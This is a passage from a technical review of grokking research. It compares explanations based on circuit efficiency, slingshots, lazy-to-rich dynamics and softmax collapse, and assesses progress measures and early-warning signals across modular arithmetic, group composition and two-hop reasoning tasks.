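Varma and colleagues kept the network's size fixed. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied it, again on addition modulo 113. A one-layer transformer of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The critical dataset size thus fell as networks grew, while the number of random answers they could memorize rose. The two curves therefore cross, dividing the possible training runs into four kinds.

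| Size of training set | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Too large to memorize | Memorizes part of the data, then generalizes to some degree while training accuracy also rises |
| Small enough to memorize, below the critical size | Memorizes and stays there |
| Close to the critical size | Generalizes late and partially |
| Small enough to memorize, above the critical size | Groks |

Huang and colleagues call the second kind ungrokking, although those networks never generalized. Varma and colleagues use the word for networks that lose a generalization they already had.

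The scheme predicts double descent, a pattern in which test performance improves as models grow, gets worse, and then improves again. With a fairly small training set, the smallest networks can't memorize everything and have to generalize somewhat. Medium networks memorize it all. Large networks have a critical size smaller than the training set, so they grok. With 2,600 training pairs, networks of width 24 to 40 had zero validation accuracy. With 3,000 pairs there was a shallower dip between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 there was none. A harder rule should raise the critical size and deepen the dip. With (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 pairs, validation accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which it had not done for plain addition.

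Weight norms fell as networks grokked but rose when networks too small to memorize began to generalize. In these small networks, the training loss drove generalization, so greater efficiency is not the only reason a network learns the rule.

Huang and colleagues inferred the circuits from validation accuracy instead of measuring them. The efficiency account also does not yet explain the observation that larger networks have a smaller critical dataset size.

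Efficiency explains why the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one, but the delay depends on how fast the network learns each. In the preprint *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured both speeds in two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000, trained on half of the table for division modulo a prime. They defined generalization time as the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half. To measure memorization time, they trained the same network on random answers with the same information content and recorded when it had learned 99% of them.

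The networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For modulus 113, the 6,328 training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a network with some 55,000 weights should be able to memorize them. Yet networks well above this size still generalized without delay, because memorizing was slow. Memorization time rose exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. According to the fitted formula, a network that needs half its capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize the data, and one that needs a tenth takes about 37.

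Generalization also gets faster as networks grow, but less steeply over the relevant range, so beyond some size networks memorize first and grokking appears. Song and Ye compared this crossing point with the smallest network that grokked in all ten seeds, for ten primes between 97 and 139. The two had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the crossing point overestimated the size by about 48%. Their fitted formulas also imply that above a prime of about 168 no network would grok in every seed. Some networks did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199, so the formulas correctly predicted a limit but placed it too low. Song and Ye acknowledge that the generalization time is an imperfect measure because a network may also be memorizing during it.

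The explanation still needs efficiency as well as learning speed. The learning times of the two circuits can predict whether a network memorizes before it generalizes, but they don't explain why it later drops the memorized answers or why ungrokking occurs.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their efficiency explanation. They suggest that something else in training also favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to its effect.

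One candidate explanation is the slingshot mechanism. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on modular division with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the last layer's weights repeatedly grew quickly until the training loss spiked, then levelled off. The hidden features hardly changed while the norm grew but changed rapidly at the spikes, when validation accuracy also tended to jump.

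Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, ε, and after memorization the gradients are small enough for ε to matter. When Thilak and colleagues increased ε, slingshots became rarer and grokking came later. With ε at 10⁻⁵, there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 updates. But a larger ε also makes every update smaller when gradients are tiny, so these results don't prove that slingshots cause generalization. Most of Varma and colleagues' runs used weight decay and grokked without slingshots, so slingshots at most take over the role of weight decay in networks trained without it.

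In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain grokking by changes in a network's hidden features instead of its weight norm. A network in the lazy regime fits the data using its initial features, much as a linear model would, while a network in the rich regime changes its features. They argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy with features poorly suited to the task, and has enough data to generalize eventually but not so much that test loss follows training loss throughout.

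The account also predicts how to remove the delay. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), a position paper, starting with smaller weights or enlarging the targets puts a network in the rich regime from the beginning. Kumar and colleagues found that such changes eliminate the delay in various settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that fits the data, followed by a slow drift towards the solution typical of the rich regime. Weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift, and without it the transition tends to be later and less sharp.

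The two accounts complement each other. Varma and colleagues assume that the generalizing circuit is slow to learn and list the reason as an open question. One reason is that a network in the lazy regime is not yet changing its features, so it can't build the circuit. Efficiency then explains why the network leaves a solution that already fits the training data.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that many networks trained without weight decay fail to grok because of rounding errors, which Nanda and Lieberum had already identified as a partial cause of slingshots. With 113 possible answers in single precision, the loss on an example rounds to zero once the correct logit leads by about 21, and the gradient on the correct answer becomes zero too. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

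To test the idea, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. Generalization stopped when the collapse began, which happened earlier in single precision than in double and earlier with less data. They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this change, a network trained on 40% of the pairs grokked where it had previously stayed at chance, and its weight norm rose substantially in the process.

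The logits become large because, after a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient points in a direction that only scales them up. This lowers the loss without changing any answer. Removing this component from each update let the network generalize without the long delay.

A falling weight norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, and weight decay may help partly by keeping the logits small enough for the gradient to survive. Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, though the results leave room for a version of it that depends on the direction of the weights instead of their size. In linear classifiers without regularization, gradient descent slowly turns towards the solution with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between right and wrong answers for a given norm. That is close to the definition of an efficient circuit. The remaining shortfall shrinks like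 1/log t, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. Varma and colleagues name this kind of bias as a likely extension of their theory, but the proofs cover much simpler settings than a transformer trained with Adam. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight norm and grokking are often correlated but that the causal link remains unclear.

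### Whether there really are two circuits

The generalizing circuit in modular addition is well supported, since Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it and removed it by ablation. The evidence for the memorizing circuit is weaker. Varma and colleagues say they don't understand how memorization works, so they define its logits as whatever remains after subtracting the cosine waves at all 56 frequencies. This definition counts everything in the network outside the Fourier algorithm as memorization, including noise and partly formed features.

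The subtraction also attributes some of the memorized logits to the generalizing circuit. For the idealized lookup table described earlier, which has only memorized, the method would split the correct logit of 20 into a Fourier logit of about 6 and a memorized logit of about 14. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the generalizing circuit and underestimates the memorizing one.

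Tracking the Fourier part and the remainder through a randomly chosen run still gave a sensible picture. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By step 1,500 the Fourier part gave the correct answer a larger logit than the remainder did, but test loss didn't begin to fall until around step 3,500. Between steps 200 and 1,500 both logits rose while the norm fell, so the network was improving both circuits rather than replacing one with the other.

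Several results suggest that networks can learn more than two circuits. Varma and colleagues distinguish memorization that treats a + b and b + a alike from memorization that does not, and the early test accuracy in the addition experiment of Merrill and colleagues fits the first kind. The pauses in semi-grokking seem to come from a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. Two circuits are enough for the theory because small arithmetic tasks seem to have one cluster of inefficient solutions that are learned quickly and one of efficient solutions that are learned slowly, with little between them. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on this gap, and they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

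Researchers usually have to start from greatly inflated weights to produce grokking outside small algorithmic datasets. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that an explanation of grokking is worth little unless it also improves general theories of learning. The efficiency explanation meets this standard better than most, because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, and because networks of any size have to divide a limited weight norm among their circuits.

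## Progress measures for other tasks whose solution is known

In modular addition, the algorithm contributes a few cosine waves to the logits. For any other task, researchers first have to identify the corresponding part of the logits, and a mistake at that stage affects every curve they plot afterwards.

### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n signs, and the label is the product of the signs at k hidden positions, the set S. Barak and colleagues derived a quantity called the Fourier gap by working out how the gradient changes a single neuron's weights early in training, not by reverse-engineering a trained network.

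For strings of signs, the counterpart of a wave is χ_T(x), the product of the signs at some set of positions T. Every function f of the string is a weighted sum of these products. The weight on χ_T, written f̂(T), is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all strings. The label is χ_S.

Take a ReLU neuron at the start of training, while the network's output is still close to zero. Let g(x) be 1 for strings that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. The gradient pushes the neuron's weight on position i in proportion to the average of g(x)·χ_S(x)·x_i. If i is a hidden position, multiplying by x_i cancels that sign and leaves a product of k − 1 signs. Otherwise the result is a product of k + 1 signs. Therefore

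push on a hidden position i = ĝ(S without i)

push on any other position i = ĝ(S with i added)

The neuron has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

|ĝ(S⁻)| ≥ |ĝ(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one position from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. The values below are calculated for a neuron with equal weights on all positions, which is active when most of the signs are +1.

| Signs in the string (n) | Hidden positions (k) | Push on a hidden position | Push on any other position | Fourier gap |
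|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 0.088 | 0.0046 | 0.083 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.0046 | 0.0008 | 0.0038 |
| 21 | 6 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

A gap of 0.0015 is far too small to see in one batch, since averaging over 1,000 examples leaves random errors of about 0.03. But the gap pushes in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random errors partly cancel. According to Barak and colleagues, this is how training amplifies the right solution for a long time without any change in the loss or the error rate.

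Researchers can calculate the Fourier gap from theory before training begins and use it to predict that larger k will make the plateau longer. It doesn't show how much of the solution a half-trained network contains, or how well that part would perform alone. Restricted loss does, but researchers can compute it only after reverse-engineering a fully trained network. Both measures require knowing the solution, either the hidden positions or the key frequencies. Barak and colleagues also plotted the largest change in any single weight, which doesn't require this knowledge but would also grow in a network that was only memorizing.

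A restricted loss for parity would be simple to define, since it would keep only one term of the output, f̂(S)·χ_S. The leak from memorization, which complicated the measure for modular addition, would almost vanish. A table storing 1,000 of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings of 40 signs, and giving 0 for the others, would put about a billionth of its stored output into that term. Running the network on all 2⁴⁰ strings is infeasible, however, so the coefficient has to be estimated from a random sample.

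### Group composition

A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as S5. The task is to predict the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as doing two given rearrangements in order. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but in S5 the order of the operations matters.

A representation assigns a square matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. Assigning each number a the matrix that rotates by the angle w_k·a gives a representation of addition modulo 113, so each key frequency corresponds to one representation. Other groups also have representations.

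Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks solve all group composition tasks in the same way. The embeddings look up the representation matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c is the right answer. For modular addition the trace is 2·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

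Their main network had only two embedding tables and 128 ReLU neurons, with no attention, and they trained it on 40% of the S5 table for 250,000 epochs. The network used two representations. The "sign" representation is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The table gives the traces of both, and of a third representation, "standard-sign", which is their product.

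| How c differs from the right answer | Number of such c | Standard | Sign | Standard plus sign | Standard-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

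The sign alone can't solve the task, because it is 1 for half of the 120 answers and can't distinguish between them. Guessing among all 120 gives a loss of 4.79, and the sign can lower that to 4.09 at best. Adding it to the standard representation widens the right answer's lead over the next-best answer from 2 to 3. In the trained network, removing the standard representation from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.23, while removing the sign raised it only to 0.0006.

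For restricted loss, Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the neurons' activity that varies with the entries of ρ(ab) in the key representations, and passed it through the output layer. For excluded loss, they removed that part and measured the loss on the training pairs. Both measures therefore intervene one layer earlier than the modular addition measures do. They also used a numerical cutoff to decide which representations are "key", a correlation of 0.005 between a representation's traces and the logits. The 2023 work on addition had no such cutoff.

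| | Addition modulo 113 | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | epochs 0–1,400 | epochs 0–2,000 |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 |
| Excluded loss during cleanup | levels off | keeps rising |

The order of events is the same as in modular addition. Excluded loss falls with the training loss and then rises, the sum of squared weights peaks at the end of memorization, and restricted loss begins to fall before test loss does. Chughtai and colleagues also plotted the ratio of test loss to restricted loss, which measures how much of the remaining error is due to leftover memorization and falls sharply during cleanup.

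Unlike the addition network, this network learned part of the general solution, the sign, around epoch 250, long before it had finished memorizing and during a phase that is supposed to contain none of that solution. The standard representation appeared suddenly around epoch 50,000, whereas the cosine waves in the addition network grew smoothly. During the plateau, the network learned separate parts of the solution one after another. On another random seed, the network grokked twice. Test loss fell once the standard representation had displaced the memorized answers, stayed level while the network learned a five-dimensional representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

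The representations learned, and their number, also varied across 50 seeds. Some small networks learned the sign early and discarded it late in training to make room for a larger representation. A restricted loss based on the final list would have missed the sign's contribution throughout training. This is the same hindsight problem that the key frequencies have, and here it is known to occur. Efficiency alone doesn't explain which representations were learned either. Standard-sign gives a lead of 3, compared with 2 for the standard representation, and Chughtai and colleagues confirm that it performs better for the same weight norm, yet their networks learned the standard one more often.

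They repeated the analysis on seven groups. These are the average final losses of the transformers, with four seeds per group.

| Group | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 | 0.021 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 0.26 |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 46 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rearrangements of five objects (S5) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 18 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
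| Rearrangements of six objects (S6) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 292 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Removing the algorithm greatly raises the loss of every network. For the permutation groups, keeping only the algorithm lowers the loss, as it did in the original experiment. In the first row, however, the restricted loss is about 80,000 times the full loss, even though the task and the transformer's design are the same as in the work of Nanda and colleagues. A real difference between the networks is unlikely to explain this, because the neurons feed the logits through a linear map, so removing a pattern from the neurons also removes it from the logits. The cause may be a detail of the calculation. Chughtai and colleagues subtract the neurons' average activity before analysing them, and if they did not add it back, each answer's logit would shift by its own constant. Whatever the cause, a restricted loss of 0.02 in a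 fully trained network would make a curve level off far too early, so it is worth checking the final value against test loss before interpreting the earlier ones.

### Modular polynomials

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) moves from addition to other operations modulo 97, including subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as a² + b² and ab + b. Many of these have no known algorithm from which researchers could work out what to keep and what to remove, so the paper's two measures use no ablation and instead describe the shape of the embedding or of the neuron-to-logit matrix after a Fourier transform.

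For each of the m = 48 frequencies, let μ_k be the size of the cosine component and ν_k the size of the sine component. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind:

FFD = (1/2m) · Σ_k ( [μ_k > ½ max μ] + [ν_k > ½ max ν] )

where each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures how evenly cosine and sine share each frequency:

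FCR = (1/m) · Σ_k min(μ_k/ν_k, ν_k/μ_k)

In an untrained network all the components have similar sizes, so both measures start near 1. If a network trained on addition ends with five key frequencies, FFD falls to 10/96, or about 0.10. For multiplication, Furuta and colleagues found that the network uses all frequencies about equally, with a bias towards cosines, so FFD stays high and FCR falls.

Multiplication probably looks like this because the ordinary Fourier transform is the wrong one for it. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles if its embedding orders the numbers by exponent. The ordinary transform takes the numbers in their usual order, which spreads a single wave in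 the exponents evenly over all the frequencies, as pure cosine or pure sine, so a sparse solution looks dense.

An experiment with frozen parts fits this reading. Furuta and colleagues took the embedding from a network that had grokked one operation and trained the rest of a new network on another. Embeddings carried over between addition and subtraction but not between either of them and multiplication, even when the new network trained on 90% of the pairs. When they froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, addition and multiplication helped each other. This is what one would expect if the two share a method for adding angles and differ only in the lookup table. (A frozen network from subtraction hindered training even on subtraction itself, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that two tasks need different algorithms.)

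Networks trained on polynomials that factor into simpler operations combine these patterns. The network trained on ab + b, which equals (a + 1)·b, shows features of both addition and multiplication. Networks trained on harder polynomials that do not factor show no clear pattern.

FFD and FCR are easier to compute than the two losses because they need neither a list of key frequencies nor any outputs on unseen pairs. However, they are weaker evidence. Furuta and colleagues show that one or both fall as test accuracy improves, but a matrix can become sparse without the network using the components that remain. Which of the two falls depends on the operation, so a researcher has to know roughly what the solution looks like before choosing which to track. FFD also counts components above a threshold, so it changes in steps of 1/96 and does not reflect a component's growth from a tenth to four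 tenths of the largest.

### Kernel models without gradient descent

Neil Mallinar, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues showed in 2024 that grokking does not need a neural network. Their model is a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. They fitted it repeatedly, in a procedure called a Recursive Feature Machine:

1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training pairs, so the training loss is zero.
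2. Calculate how the fitted prediction changes with each input, and average the outer products of these gradients over the training examples. The result is a matrix called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
3. Use the matrix to redefine similarity, so that input directions which mattered more count for more, and go back to the first step.

On modular arithmetic, test accuracy stays near zero for the first rounds and then rises quickly to 100%. The training loss is zero in every round, and the test loss is constant at first, so neither shows in advance that accuracy will rise.

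Mallinar and colleagues tracked the matrix instead. In the finished model it has a regular structure in which each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. For addition this follows from the task. The pairs (a, b) and (a + 1, b − 1) have the same sum, so the entry that links a with b should equal the one that links a + 1 with b − 1. Circulant deviation measures how far a block A is from this pattern. With m_s for the average of all entries whose row and column numbers add up to s modulo p,

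circulant deviation = Σ_ij (A_ij − m_(i+j))² / Σ_ij A_ij²

A block of random numbers scores about 1 − 1/p, and a perfectly regular one scores 0. If a share q of the block's squared size belongs to the regular pattern and the rest is noise, the score is close to 1 − q, so it falls in proportion to progress. For multiplication, the rows and columns must first be ordered by their exponents. A block with the same number in every entry also scores 0, even though it carries no information about the sum.

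The second measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the model's current AGOP matrix and that of the fully trained model. It works for any task, but it can only be calculated after training ends. Both measures improve gradually while test accuracy is still near zero.

A Fourier transform turns a matrix of shifted rows into separate Fourier waves, and Mallinar and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the kernel model carries out the same Fourier multiplication as the transformer. But the kernel model has no weights that decay over time and no optimizer that could favour one circuit over another. The growth of suitable features is enough to produce the delay in this setting, which is further evidence that efficiency isn't the whole explanation of grokking.

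### Two-hop factual reasoning

No formula gives the right logits for questions about facts, so in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tracked a circuit they knew only in outline. They invented 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle", and trained an eight-layer transformer on these 40,000 facts and on questions that chain two of them, such as where Barack's wife was born. The model had to answer without writing down the intermediate entity (here, Michelle), called the bridge entity.

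Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar facts was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on these combinations became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Even after 2 million steps, the model could not combine 2,000 other facts that it had seen only individually.

Wang and colleagues examined saved checkpoints with two tools. The logit lens passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to see which word it most resembles. Causal tracing replaces an intermediate state with the state from a slightly different question and records the fraction of cases in which the model's answer changes. The progress measure is the causal strength of each connection, measured on 300 training examples. There is no equivalent of restricted loss, because no one knows which part of the logits belongs to the circuit.

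In the finished model, the lower layers look up the bridge entity and the upper layers look up the second fact about it. The bridge entity was readable in the middle of the network throughout the plateau, but its influence on the answer was very weak when training accuracy saturated and rose considerably during grokking. The second relation also became easier to read during grokking. So the second half of the circuit formed late, and a researcher who checked only whether the bridge entity was present would have concluded that the circuit was complete long before it was.

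Wang and colleagues explain the change by efficiency. With nine chained questions for every single fact, a memorizing circuit has to store about 380,000 answers. The generalizing circuit stores at most 80,000 facts, because it needs each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. When the researchers enlarged the data but kept the ratio of chained questions to single facts fixed, grokking came no sooner relative to fitting the training data. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, which contradicts the idea of a critical dataset size. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because extra examples in modular addition give only the memorizing circuit more to store, whereas extra entities in their task add equally to both circuits.

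In the short preprint *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a case where the behaviour appears without the circuit. They used the same kind of data to train a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, a design that can combine facts it has seen only individually. In ordinary training, the model fitted its training data by about step 100,000, recovered the bridge entity for the held-out facts over the next 200,000 steps, and learned to use it by about step one million.

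He and colleagues then added training questions in which the held-out facts appeared as the second step, but none in which they appeared as the first. The accuracy curve still had the shape of grokking, but the logit lens did not show the correct bridge entity in the middle layers when the model answered. They call such models "fake grokked". When they added questions with the held-out facts in both positions, the circuit formed within 300,000 steps, so it can form without the long delay.

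A failure to find the bridge entity with the logit lens is weak evidence by itself, because the model could store it in a form that the lens doesn't decode. A second test, in which He and colleagues continued training all the models on 2,000 new facts, strengthens the case. The models with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question, though not as the second. The fake-grokked models, despite similar test accuracy, memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The experiments cover one architecture and a few ways of adding data, so they show that the dissociation can happen but not how common it is.

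Delayed generalization doesn't show that the expected circuit has formed, even when the curve looks familiar. A progress measure for the bridge entity would have stayed low in the fake-grokked models while accuracy rose, and this disagreement would be a reason to doubt the account of the mechanism.

### Measuring the wrong algorithm

Modular addition itself has more than one solution. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second one in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. "Clock" is their name for the method of adding angles. In the "pizza" method, the network averages the points for a and b on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction of the angle w_k(a+b)/2, halfway between the two points, and the later layers can work out the sum from that direction. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, so if a and b lie nearly opposite each other,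 the average is close to the centre and says little about the sum. The logits come out as

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k · |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Small changes in settings or starting weights determined which method a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel. Furuta and colleagues mention this result and, because their transformer has attention, reasonably assume that it uses the clock method.

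Restricted loss would be misleading for a pizza network because it projects the logits onto waves in a + b, which averages over all differences between a and b. For example, with the original network's five key frequencies and all coefficients equal to 4, the right answer's logit is 20 when a equals b but only 5.2 when they differ by 12. After the projection, it is 12.7 for every pair.

| Pair | Right answer's logit | After restricting to waves in a + b | After removing those waves |
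|---|---|---|---|
| a = b | 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| a and b differ by 12 | 5.2 | 12.7 | −7.5 |

The restricted version thus hides the pairs on which the pizza method is weak and makes the circuit look more reliable than it is. The excluded version still favours the right answer when a and b are equal. A researcher would take this for memorization, although the network has memorized nothing.

The usual check on the fit, the share of logit variance explained by waves in a + b, might not reveal the mistake. That share is about 81% for these pizza logits, which is lower than in Nanda and colleagues' main network but within the range of their dropout networks, so a share at that level doesn't settle which method a network uses. A more direct test is whether the right answer's logit changes with a − b, as it does in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

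Key frequencies need more careful interpretation in networks without attention. Chughtai and colleagues' transformers had three or four key frequencies for addition modulo 113, but their networks without attention had 10 to 15. In one of these, five of the eleven key frequencies are doubles of five others, if a frequency k above 56 is counted as 113 − k. Applying ReLU to a wave produces a second wave at twice the frequency, so the list probably mixes frequencies the network learned with by-products of ReLU.

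Researchers also disagree about how networks compute group composition. Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered similar networks trained on S5 and S6 and concluded that the neurons detect which coset an element belongs to, and that the networks don't multiply matrices at all. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. Chughtai and colleagues had themselves seen embeddings that clustered by coset.

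Ablation can't easily distinguish matrix multiplication from coset detection. For example, the rearrangements of five objects that send the first object to the third place form a coset, and a function that is 1 on this coset and 0 elsewhere is a constant plus entries of the standard representation. An ablation that keeps the standard representation also keeps the coset detectors, so both accounts predict low restricted loss and high excluded loss. The curves still show when the network acquired features of this type, but they don't show that it multiplies matrices.

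## Whether an early signal predicts or causes generalization

After a run had finished, Nanda and colleagues (2023) could show that the Fourier circuit had grown for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, but they acknowledged that they could not predict when the rise would come. A measure that moves before test accuracy may not predict when accuracy will rise, and even one that predicts the timing may not track the cause.

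### Lead time

Lead time is the number of training steps by which a signal precedes the rise in test accuracy. It can depend heavily on the thresholds chosen for the signal and for test accuracy. In the original run, restricted loss led test loss by about 8,000 epochs when measured from its first decline, but by far less when measured from its sudden drop, as in Nanda and Lieberum's 2022 post.

Signals that lead test accuracy are also easy to find, because any quantity that changes while a grokking network fits its training data changes before test accuracy does. Training accuracy leads by a long way in every grokking run, as did the peak in the sum of squared weights in the original one. Even an alarm that always went off at epoch 2,000 would lead by thousands of epochs in such a run. None of these signals shows that a circuit is forming, and all of them would also appear in a network that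 memorizes and never generalizes.

To be useful for prediction, a signal should appear earlier in runs that generalize earlier, and it should predict the timing better than a simple guess such as the average of previous runs. It should also be absent from runs that never generalize. The share of those runs in which it appears is the false alarm rate. To show that the signal tracks a cause, an experiment has to change what the signal measures and check whether this changes when the model generalizes.

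### Synchronized neurons in 179 grokking runs

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, a single-author preprint, applied several of these tests to one signal, the synchronization of hidden neurons. For each neuron in the first MLP layer of a two-layer transformer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs that share an answer, which gives one number per answer. A Fourier transform of these numbers, or its counterpart for groups where order matters, identifies the neuron's strongest frequency or representation. If R is the number of candidates and s is the share of neurons that have the most popular one, then

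synchronization = (s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

The score is 1 when all neurons share one frequency. Multiplication modulo 97 has 48 candidate frequencies, so a score of 0.5 means that about 51% of the neurons share one. A run counted as synchronized once its score stayed at 0.5 or above for 500 steps.

The experiment covered nine tasks (multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, and composition in six groups), with 20 random seeds each. Of the 180 runs, 179 grokked. All 179 memorized their training data first, and in every task memorization preceded grokking by more, on average, than synchronization did. Synchronization's lead over grokking is therefore no evidence that it detects a circuit.

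The synchronization step was also a poor predictor of when a network would grok. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Pooled over the tasks, the correlation between the synchronization step and the grokking step was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank. The table compares two ways of predicting when a run will grok. One uses only the average grokking step for the task. The other takes the step at which the network synchronized and adds the task's average gap between synchronization and grokking. The errors are standard deviations, in steps.

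| Task | Rank correlation | Error using the average grokking step | Error using synchronization plus the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements of five objects (S5) | 0.53 | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 0.17 | 3,377 | 3,267 |
| Addition of pairs, modulo 4 and 5 | 0.26 | 1,107 | 1,466 |
| Addition of pairs, modulo 5 and 5 | 0.11 | 684 | 1,261 |
| Addition of pairs, modulo 8 and 9 | −0.16 | 208 | 816 |
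| Addition of pairs, modulo 8 and 8 | 0.15 | 271 | 1,190 |
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 0.32 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | −0.08 | 549 | 1,110 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 0.29 | 289 | 1,124 |

The guess that ignores the network is better in eight of the nine tasks. The correlation for S5 looks decent, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine tasks.

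Sivasankar suggests that the wait after synchronization depends on how fast weight decay removes the memorized solution, a rate that agreement between neurons doesn't measure. The neurons may also matter less than they appear to. In an earlier modular addition run, removing this MLP layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

The first version of the preprint called synchronization a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. Sivasankar withdrew both claims. The causal evidence came from an experiment that changed weight decay after the neurons had synchronized but never changed the synchronization itself. The significance test compared the score with scores for shuffled labels, but these were identical apart from rounding error, so the test could not distinguish a signal from chance.

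One comparison in the revised version avoids the problem with memorization because it applies different readings to the same network. For multiplication, Sivasankar listed the answers by exponent (which turns multiplication into addition), in their natural order and in random orders before taking the Fourier transform. The exponent order crossed the threshold first in 59 of 60 networks, but it had a head start because untrained networks already score higher in this order. When each reading instead had to rise by the same amount above its untrained level, the exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. When a circuit seems to form therefore depends partly on how the researcher looks for it. The lead over grokking also varied, and with modulus 113, 7 of 20 networks synchronized only when they grokked or later.

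### Short pulses of weight decay

In the preprint *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) changed the training instead of only observing it. They saved each network's complete state, including the optimizer's running averages, every 25 epochs along the plateau. From each saved state they started ten copies, raised or lowered the weight decay of each copy by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, and then restored the original value. The copies continued until they generalized or reached epoch 40,000. The 70 runs produced 23,926 starting points and 239,260 copies.

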